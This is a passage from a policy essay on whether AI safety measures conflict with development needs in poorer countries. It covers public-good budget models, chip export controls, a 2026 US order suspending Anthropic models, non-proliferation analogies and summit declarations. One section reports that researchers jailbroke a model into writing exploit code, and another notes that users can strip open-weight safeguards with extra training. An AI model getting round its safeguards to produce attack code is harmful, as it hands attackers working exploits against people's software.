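An advocate of development could draw the opposite lesson from Bataan, that fear of an accident left Filipinos paying for a power station that gave them no electricity. Whether the decision not to run the plant was wise depends on how likely an accident was, and we can't learn that from the fact that it never ran. Since there was no accident, Bataan also doesn't show who suffers most from one.

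The case supports the narrower rule that a government should settle serious safety questions before making a large investment it can't undo. This rule applies well to a national data centre or an identity system that every citizen must use, but much less to a chatbot subscription that a ministry can cancel next month.

The IAEA is the more useful part of the comparison because it shows that one institution can offer technology and safety together. But a country has less control over a frontier model it rents than over a reactor it operates, which it can inspect and shut down. It usually can't examine how the developer trained the model, and ending its own access leaves the model running everywhere else. Training like the IAEA's could help officials choose and monitor AI systems, but it would give them no control over what happens in a frontier laboratory.

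### Why a small country might pay nothing

Even if developing countries have a great deal to lose from an AI catastrophe, it doesn't follow that they should pay to prevent one. Preventing a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because nobody can exclude a country from the protection and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the others. People tend to spend too little on public goods because they can benefit from what others pay for.

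The budget model from the opening section shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose a small country has a budget of 10 and the chance of escaping catastrophe starts at 0.5. Its safety spending has little effect on laboratories in other countries, so each unit raises the chance by only 0.001. If it spends nothing on safety, its expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5.0. If it spends one unit, the benefit falls to 0.501 × 9, or about 4.5. Safety spending would increase the expected benefit only if each unit raised the chance by more than 0.05, 50 times as much as it does here.

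Now suppose there are 100 such countries and their contributions add up. The table shows the result for one of them.

| Who spends one unit on safety | Chance of escape | Budget left | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.500 | 10 | 5.00 |
| Only this country | 0.501 | 9 | 4.51 |
| All 100 countries | 0.600 | 9 | 5.40 |
| The 99 others | 0.599 | 10 | 5.99 |

Every country is better off if all of them pay than if none do, but each is better off paying nothing itself, whatever the others decide. The numbers are invented, as before, but the same pattern appears whenever a country bears the full cost of its contribution and receives only a tiny part of the benefit. So the catastrophe claim can be correct about what the world needs without giving Malawi a reason to spend its own money.

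Abungu and colleagues nearly concede this. They write that domestic efforts against these risks "may have limited usefulness", because people can get around a national block on an AI service and the service's data centres may be abroad. They want Global South countries to focus on influencing how others develop AI.

### Frontier states should pay

One reply is that the states where companies build frontier models should pay for prevention. These states have the most power over the risk, receive much of the profit, and are rich enough for prevention to be in their own interest. Suppose a state with a budget of 1,000 faces the same odds, and each unit it spends also raises the chance of escape by 0.001. It does best by spending 250, which raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 and its own expected benefit from 500 to 562.5. The small country's expected benefit then rises from 5.0 to 7.5, although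 it has paid nothing.

Rivalry could spoil this result. If the United States and China each fear that caution will let the other pull ahead, both may spend less than either would alone. A rich state that considers only its own benefit will also spend less than would be best for the whole world.

The same principle can apply to cleaning up damage. More than 100 organisations have asked governments, technology providers and AI developers to help pay to defend critical infrastructure whose operators lack resources, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. This reply is convincing, but it gives up part of the original argument, because it means that the United States and China should put safety first while Malawi remains free to spend its budget on electricity.

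### Local defences benefit the country that buys them

Much of what Wiaterek and Perlo recommend is not a global public good. When a country sets up an incident response team, for example, its own hospitals and banks get most of the benefit.

The gains may be large. MEA Tech Watch reports an estimate that a developing country could raise its income per person by 1.5% by moving from the quarter of countries with the most cyber incidents to the quarter with the fewest. In the budget model, a country with a budget of 10 could spend up to about 0.15 on this improvement before the cost outweighed the gain. Current cybersecurity spending is low in countries such as India and Mexico, at around $1 per person a year, compared with $30 in the United States and Canada. The 1.5% estimate may be too high if countries with few incidents also tend to be better governed in other ways.

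The need is growing too. According to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*, disclosed cyber incidents rose by an average of 21% a year over a decade, or nearly sevenfold in total. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting. Outside money can also help. The World Bank (2026) lists national response teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic among the results of its work.

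This reply answers the public-good objection for everyday security, and it makes the vulnerability claim a good reason for poor countries to spend some of their own money. It does little to support the catastrophe claim, because a response team in Freetown that can get a hospital running again after an attack still can't stop a developer abroad from losing control of a far more capable system.

### Small countries can pool their influence

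Influence need not cost much. In the budget model, a small country gains from raising the chance of escape by 0.001 if it spends less than about 0.02 units, or 0.2% of its budget. A vote or a joint statement may well cost less than that, although it takes time from officials who are already scarce. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that regional bodies, such as the African AI Council, could pool scientific talent and speak for their members on potentially catastrophic risks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

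*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that some countries outside the main AI powers, such as India, Singapore and Brazil, could directly affect whether dangerous AI emerges. These countries may host data centres used to train advanced models, supply the workers who rate models' answers, or have developers capable of modifying openly released models. Most low-income countries have much less of this leverage.

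The argument opens with a quotation from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who warn that a single badly governed country or company could undermine efforts to control AI everywhere. If that is true, it is a mistake to treat every contribution as a small addition to a total, as the budget model does. Safety would be more like a dyke, where a breach in one weak stretch can flood everyone, and strengthening one country's safeguards might make everyone considerably safer. The comparison fits misuse fairly well, because criminals can operate from wherever enforcement is weakest, but it fits the training of frontier models poorly. Only a few countries have companies that can train such models, so the weak points for that danger are in the richest and most powerful states.

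Coalitions of developing countries can change international rules. Abungu and colleagues note that such countries influenced intellectual property rules by arguing that public health matters more than patents, but also affected climate negotiations by arguing that moving away from fossil fuels would hinder growth. The researchers ask what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. A coalition that believed this could use its influence to weaken safety rules.

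## When safety restrictions limit access to AI

Developing countries have the clearest reason to oppose safety rules when those rules limit their access to AI. Some safety measures deliberately limit access by restricting who may use or build powerful models. How much a measure harms development depends on whom it excludes and for how long.

| Measure | Risk it aims to reduce | Whom it excludes | For how long |
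|---|---|---|---|
| Staged or selective release | Misuse before defenders can prepare | Everyone outside a chosen group | Usually weeks or months |
| Withholding model weights | Misuse that nobody can stop or undo | People who want to run or adapt the model themselves | Often indefinitely |
| Chip export controls | Military and AI development by rival states | Buyers in listed countries who can't get a licence | Until the government changes the rule |
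| Licences for models | Release or transfer to dangerous users | Anyone the licence doesn't cover | Until officials grant a licence or drop the requirement |
| Pacing | Abilities that outrun safeguards, including loss of control | Everyone, from models that don't yet exist | As long as the pause lasts |

A staged release can restrict some users more than others. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Being outside the programme made very little difference to a teacher or a farmer, but it mattered more to a national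 computer security team, because the classifiers often block work such as searching one's own software for flaws.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and improve its safeguards, but it can't recall weights it has published. Withholding weights mainly affects users such as a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records abroad, or a university that wants to adapt the model to a local language. Companies usually decide for themselves whether to publish weights. The United States created an export control on certain model weights in January 2025, but soon announced that it would not enforce the control and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

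### Chips for Brazil and Indonesia

The same November rule tightened the chip controls that the United States has been expanding since October 2022 to limit China's access to computing power. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that rents companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

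Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian university has to apply for one. The rule has no end date, but officials may approve most applications, in which case it will mainly cause delay. Even so, the exemption makes it easier for Brazilians to rent computing power from American firms than to own it, and ownership is a large part of what advocates of capacity building want.

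These controls are weak evidence that fear of catastrophe harms development. Their stated purpose is national security, and rivalry with China would give the United States a reason to restrict chips even if nobody worried about losing control of AI.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company would need a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described this as a ban on all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The letter was slightly narrower, because the legal definition of a foreign person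 leaves out lawful US residents, such as green-card holders, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available.

The government gave two reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

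Anthropic, which had a very popular product to defend, later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

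The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Those promises include reporting malicious activity and cooperating with the government on rules for future models. By late November there were no reports that he had used this power.

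Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer. Project Glasswing had opened to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, only ten days before the order. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, treats their access as restored on 1 July. But Anthropic's announcement named only American organisations as having Mythos 5 back, and said the company was still working with the government on access for international partners.

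The order probably did little direct harm to development, since most people went without one model for less than three weeks and could use the next best in the meantime. The lasting harm is uncertainty. A health ministry planning a service on an American model now knows that the service could disappear without notice or appeal. European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) warned that access to leading models could come to depend on citizenship. The Forum represents European AI companies and was asking for more public money for European models, but its warning fairly describes the order's terms.

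Observers disagree about whether this was a safety measure. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous if malicious people use it. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while his order covered British hospitals and Ghanaian schools. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China.

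The legal basis was also doubtful, because someone who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives the model itself. The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation would justify limits on suspicious mass use, which a company can look for without excluding whole nationalities.

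The technical fix also applied to American and foreign users alike. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Officials could have asked for the same fix on 12 June. They might reply that they couldn't leave a dangerous model running while Anthropic worked on it. That is a fair argument for briefly suspending the model for everyone, but not for treating a nurse in Accra differently from one in Ohio.

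A routine check before release would harm other countries less. Under an executive order President Trump signed earlier in June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Kessler made this sound less voluntary when he told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that route. Such a check delays access by a month at most, if the model is then released to everyone. The next step, in which officials help choose "trusted partners" for early access, is a greater threat to foreign users. OpenAI has already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

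### Pakistan, India and the fear of gatekeeping

Pakistan supported pacing on one condition. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. A year earlier, its defence minister had told a Council debate that AI must not become a tool of coercion or a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. But Pakistan does not object to every restriction. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it warned that advanced military AI could spread to armed groups outside any government's control.

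India makes the broader claim that every nation has the right to develop its own models. Its Permanent Mission to the UN had put this more bluntly at the Security Council in September 2025: "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted."

Whether slowing AI development also limits who has access to it depends on what the leading companies stop doing. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of ability and improves by 10 points a year, while the best Indian model scores 70 and improves by 8. After two years without a pause, the scores are 120 and 86, and the gap has grown from 30 points to 34. If the leaders stop training more capable models for those two years, the gap shrinks to 14. A pause by the leaders can therefore help countries that build their own models, but countries that only rent models lose two years of improvement.

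The result is different if the leaders pause releasing new models but keep training them. The public then has a model that scores 100, while the company, and perhaps its government, uses one that scores 120. Dar's warning applies well to this kind of pacing. It also applies to rules that cover models far below the frontier and require paperwork so expensive that only the largest firms can comply.

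India's claim is compatible with a limit on frontier models as long as Indian models stay below the limit. Once an Indian laboratory reaches it, either the limit applies to India or other countries have little reason to accept it. A country's right to build its own models can't be unconditional if those models might endanger everyone else.

### What non-proliferation promised

On the day Washington lifted the controls on Anthropic, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison suggests an obvious precedent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, was meant to limit a dangerous technology without denying its benefits to everyone else. It rests on three promises:

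- States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material.
- All members keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and those that can help others to do so agree to cooperate.
- All members agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. This matters most for the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

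States have mostly kept the first promise. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. States have partly kept the second promise, and many countries have received help with nuclear medicine, farming and power. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then formed a group to coordinate export controls, and many developing countries complained that these controls reduced the access the treaty had promised them.

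The nuclear-weapon states have a much worse record on the third promise. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal. This record gives countries good reason to be cautious about accepting restraint now in return for a promise of restraint later.

India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, so India's suspicion of rules about who may build AI has a long history.

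The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor template for governing AI. Inspectors can count nuclear material and visit enrichment plants, but a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives. Chips are easier to track, which is one reason export controls concentrate on them. Nuclear inspectors can also measure uranium enrichment, which is about 5% or less for most power reactors and usually about 90% for weapons. No comparable measurement separates a model that finds software flaws for a hospital from one that finds them for an attacker.

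Exclusion from frontier AI could also harm a country more than exclusion from nuclear power. A country can do well without nuclear power, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier models may come to support a large part of the economy.

The biggest difference is that an AI treaty would depend on restraint by the leading states, the part of the nuclear bargain that has worked worst. The NPT demands most from countries without nuclear weapons, but a promise by Nigeria not to build frontier models would do little to prevent a loss of control elsewhere. Other countries would be sensible to ask for restraint by the leading states, and for access to AI, at the start.

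### Guaranteed access and shared computing

One remedy is to guarantee every country access to safe uses. A supplier could block named functions, such as writing attack code, but would not be allowed to cut off a country's schools and clinics. Any wider suspension would need published reasons, an end date and a way to appeal. Fable 5 shows that selective blocking is technically feasible, because when its classifiers block a request, a less capable model answers the user instead.

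The political part is harder, because Anthropic can't guarantee access that the US government may withdraw. A guarantee would have to bind the government too, and Lutnick's letters show how much discretion it wants to keep. Cyber defence is also hard to classify as a safe use. A country with no working incident response team could gain a great deal from a model like Mythos 5, but so could a criminal who bribed someone with access to it. Glasswing could admit teams from poorer countries on the same conditions as NATO, which would reduce the unfairness but not remove the risk.

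Shared computing helps most with training. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, whereas training costs a huge sum however few people use the model. Countries that share a data centre can split that sum. A regional centre in Brazil or Indonesia would now need an American licence for its chips, but it might be a good candidate for one. Officials worry that chips will disappear or that Chinese firms will rent them, and a few large sites that record who uses their machines are easier to check than hundreds of private buyers. The United States could license a centre on the condition that it allows such checks, rather than decide by country.

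### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give the most secure access, because nobody can switch off a copy that a university already holds. They were also a practical alternative in June. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report.

The same permanence makes open-weight models risky. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by adding a classifier to a model on its own servers. A developer that has published its model's weights can't add one to copies on other people's machines, and users can often remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. If a model could seriously help someone start a pandemic, one careless release of its weights would be enough to create that danger.

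Open weights don't end dependence either, because some licences forbid certain uses and running a large model still takes expensive chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on some abilities and more than six months overall. They expect governments to press developers not to publish weights once open models approach dangerous levels of ability, which would widen the gap.

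That delay also limits what selective release can achieve. Suppose a company restricts a model that is very good at hacking, and an open model catches up six months later. Defenders have had six months to repair their software, but after that the restriction mostly keeps honest users from abilities that attackers can already get. Selective release should therefore have an end date, and poorer countries' software should be among the first to be repaired. If governments also stopped developers from publishing open models with the same abilities, the protection could last longer, but honest users would also be excluded for longer.

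### A frontier project for middle-sized economies

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to build frontier models together by sharing computing power, researchers and data. Their group includes Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. They argue that without such cooperation, a country outside the United States and China has to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind.

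The plan is expensive. The proposal cites projections that the leading computing cluster of 2028 will cost about $20.6 billion, nearly seven times the $3 billion target for the UN's proposed Global Fund. The United States is also far ahead. In October 2025 it had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 had about 79,000 between them. The proposal's most encouraging figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this includes people who grew up in India and have spent 20 years at a company in California, and many such people may not want to move.

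Hatz, who also worked on the proposal, and Andersson Lipcsey add that no one has yet shown that training one model across several countries' data centres works at the largest scale. The project would still need chips, most of them designed by American companies.

The poorest countries may struggle to join the partnership. The proposal guarantees access to its members, which would contribute chips, energy, money or researchers. Malawi has little of these to offer, and might only gain a third supplier to depend on. A third supplier would help a country that fears being cut off, but another frontier developer is also another place where an accident could happen. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. It would do more for both safety and access if members agreed in advance to outside testing and reserved some of the computing power for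 countries that can't pay.

### Where access and safety really conflict

The trade-off between safety and access is smallest when the supplier keeps control of the model after granting access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests from anyone, so it has little reason to exclude a country. Licensing a release can also keep the trade-off small if the tests are quick and the conditions concern the model's behaviour. Cyber defence is the main exception, because useful and dangerous requests look so alike.

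Publishing the weights of any model that could help cause a catastrophe involves a trade-off between access and safety, because the supplier can't give a university in Nairobi a copy without risking that everyone gets one. Most of the models that clinics and schools need are far less dangerous, and withholding those would do little for safety. Chips are an intermediate case, because a seller can't easily take them back, but inspections can replace some of the blanket restrictions on countries.

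Pacing delays the benefits of new models, however it is designed. Governments can still decide who bears the burden of that delay. Existing models could do far more in countries where few people can afford them or use them in their own language. During a pause, the leading companies could use some of the computing power they had reserved for training to offer existing models in those countries at low prices. This would put into practice the Finnish-Norwegian appeal's clause against widening the gap in access.

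## Whether development-first language lets powerful states avoid constraints

Pakistan worries that powerful states will use safety as an excuse to shut others out. Critics of the recent AI summits have the opposite worry, that powerful states talk about development to avoid rules for themselves. Their argument has four steps:

1. A powerful state favours growth and access as a summit's theme.
2. Negotiators produce a text that lists opportunities and promises to respect national sovereignty.
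3. Duties on frontier developers drop out, because they don't fit the theme and could cost signatures.
4. The powerful state signs at no cost to itself, and gains markets or allies.

Most of these critics were responding to the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The United States supported the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises the power of technology companies, took this as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

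In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, written for the same institute, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) focus on vocabulary. For example, they think powerful companies have taken over the word "sovereignty", which has a history in anticolonial struggles. They found the summit's commitments vague and mostly about adoption, while governments and companies announced data-centre investments on the sidelines. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* adds that the declaration uses the word "power" only as part of "empowerment".

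The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained that the summit avoided firm accountability measures, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control, but these "didn't make it to the official outcome" (*India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

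The critics agree that the text was too weak but disagree about what it should have contained. Brakel's institute campaigns on catastrophic risk. Deshmukh and Samdub are more concerned about welfare systems, data workers and corporate power. They dismiss talk of existential risk as a preoccupation of billionaires, so a return to the Bletchley agenda would not satisfy them.

### Eight texts compared

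If the argument is right, texts about development should place lighter demands on frontier developers than texts about safety do, and powerful states should sign the development texts more readily. The table covers the main texts since 2023.

| Text | Framing | United States | China | Britain | Duty on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Safety | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
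| UN resolution, March 2024 | Safe AI for sustainable development | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | None |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | None, but companies made separate voluntary promises |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Capacity building | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused | None |
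| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Shared benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed | None, but companies made separate voluntary promises |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | Safety | Not a first signer | Not a first signer | Not a first signer | None, but it asks for mandatory testing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Safety and security | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Voluntary promises on disclosure, evaluation and shutdown |

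"Consensus" means that the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country had to sign it.

None of the eight texts creates a legal duty for a frontier developer. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights binds the states that ratify it, but it lets them choose how to apply its principles to private companies and isn't about frontier models.

China's signatures fit the argument best, since it signed both development-first summit texts but only one of the four safety-first texts. The United States signed one development-first text and two safety-first texts, while Britain signed one development-first text and three safety-first texts. These numbers are far too small to establish a pattern, and the American record also reflects a change of president. Joe Biden's government signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump's government made the later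 decisions.

### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The Paris statement of February 2025 is an awkward case for the critics. It called for capacity building in developing countries, and 58 countries signed it along with the European Union and the African Union, Business Standard reports. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also affirmed that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies", but it put no duty on developers. A powerful state that wanted to appear cooperative without accepting constraints should therefore have signed it.

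The United States refused, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should "ask whether that regulation is for the benefit of our people". eTrade for all, which quotes the speech, welcomed the summit's shift from speculative risks to jobs and innovation.

Washington was worried about too many rules, but Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with the harder questions about national security.

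A year later both signed in New Delhi. Differences between the two texts may explain why the United States did. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the Paris signatories also wanted to avoid market concentration and promote coordination in international governance. Neither aim suits a government that wants its own companies to lead the market free of international oversight. The New Delhi Declaration instead combined respect for national sovereignty with "voluntary and non-binding" principles, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

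The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. Comparing the two summits gives the critics some support, because the United States signed once the text was less demanding. But both summits had a development theme, so the theme can't explain why the United States refused one text and signed the other.

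Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi signatories said only that a deeper understanding of AI's security aspects "remains important", and they recognised voluntary measures led by industry. By the standard it had applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. It may have found refusing easier in Paris, where Washington refused too, than in New Delhi, where it would have been the only one of the three not to sign.

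### The texts that Washington and Beijing did not sign

The first signers of the Finnish-Norwegian call came from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the list published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Some of them were not firmly opposed, however. British prime minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call.

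The United States did not sign that text either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Neither did China or two of the largest American developers, Google and Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

American officials have been open about their reasons for opposing such texts. In September, Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy, the Jamaica Gleaner reports. At the Security Council that month, Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, summarized Trump's position: "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition."

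None of these reasons concerns development needs in the Global South, such as clinics in Malawi. When the United States talks about growth in this context, it mostly means American growth. It rejects international constraints openly and doesn't need to appeal to development in the Global South to do so.

China's position is less clear. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Yet it did not join a call that asked UN members to explore a new institution. China may have objected less to the content than to the sponsors, most of which were Western governments. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson commenting on an American-led alliance opposed ideological dividing lines and "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which quotes the remarks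 in Chinese.

### China's offer to developing countries

China uses development language much more than the United States does, and has built an institution around it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and Cuba (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). President Xi Jinping described WAICO as a major move to answer the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). António Guterres, who attended the ceremony, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

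*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. That is roughly eight people per country each year if the places are shared equally among about 130 developing countries. Eight trained people would make a difference to a ministry with two AI specialists, but they wouldn't give a country the electricity or computing power it lacks.

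WAICO is outside the UN system, although China presents itself as the UN's defender on AI. Just Security describes China's promotion of multilateral cooperation as a response to American export controls and talk of dominance. If so, WAICO offers China allies while the United States tries to restrict its access to chips.

Participants in a Brookings discussion in July saw WAICO's launch as more of a public relations exercise than a source of clear commitments. Some suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. WAICO's founding agreement does mention safety, and Chinese law already requires many public AI services to pass security assessments. China therefore does regulate its developers, but joining WAICO gives other countries no obvious way to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

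### America's offer to developing countries

The United States mainly offers products. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted the American AI Exports Program, which lets other countries build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models. Several US agencies would help finance the exports, and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would help countries use them. Another program would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages. Kratsios also reminded his hosts that Trump had scrapped a Biden-era export rule that put India in a "second tier".

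He described all this as a route to sovereignty, telling the summit that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology." Four months later, his government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two best models. Brookings reports that in July many of Washington's partners were still seeking reassurance that they could rely on American frontier models.

These partners belong to Pax Silica, an alliance the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. India joined during the New Delhi summit. Ten more partners joined in June, including Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the European Union, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

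In November the United States and nine partners, including India and Britain, signed another declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to treat the security of their AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. According to 观察者网, the declaration covers ports and energy systems as well as chips, but contains no binding export restrictions or common list of controlled technologies.

Pax Silica has little money for development. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. At most, they would total $150 million, or 5% of the target for the UN's proposed Global Fund. The money would go to a system for verifying and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. That could help Panamanian trade, but it would do little to help schools that lack reliable internet.

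American business did gain in New Delhi, where, according to Abel Torres of the US Chamber of Commerce, new investments created export channels and strengthened American leadership in the Global South's AI market. India gained too, and its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. Nolan notes that India's own conglomerates probably account for much of that, so the figure is a poor measure of what American firms gained.

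The fourth step of the critics' argument is therefore well supported. Both powers talked about access to win customers or partners, and neither accepted an international duty in return. But their partners often deal with both sides. Within three weeks, Kazakhstan both helped found WAICO and joined Pax Silica, and in September its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. A government that joins all three is probably accepting offers from several sides, and it would be wrong to assume that either power controls it.

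### Safety-first texts were voluntary too

The strongest objection to the argument is that powerful states could also sign safety texts without accepting any constraints. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and neither had to change a law. The Seoul Declaration was no more binding. The difference lay in the promises companies made alongside the governments' texts.

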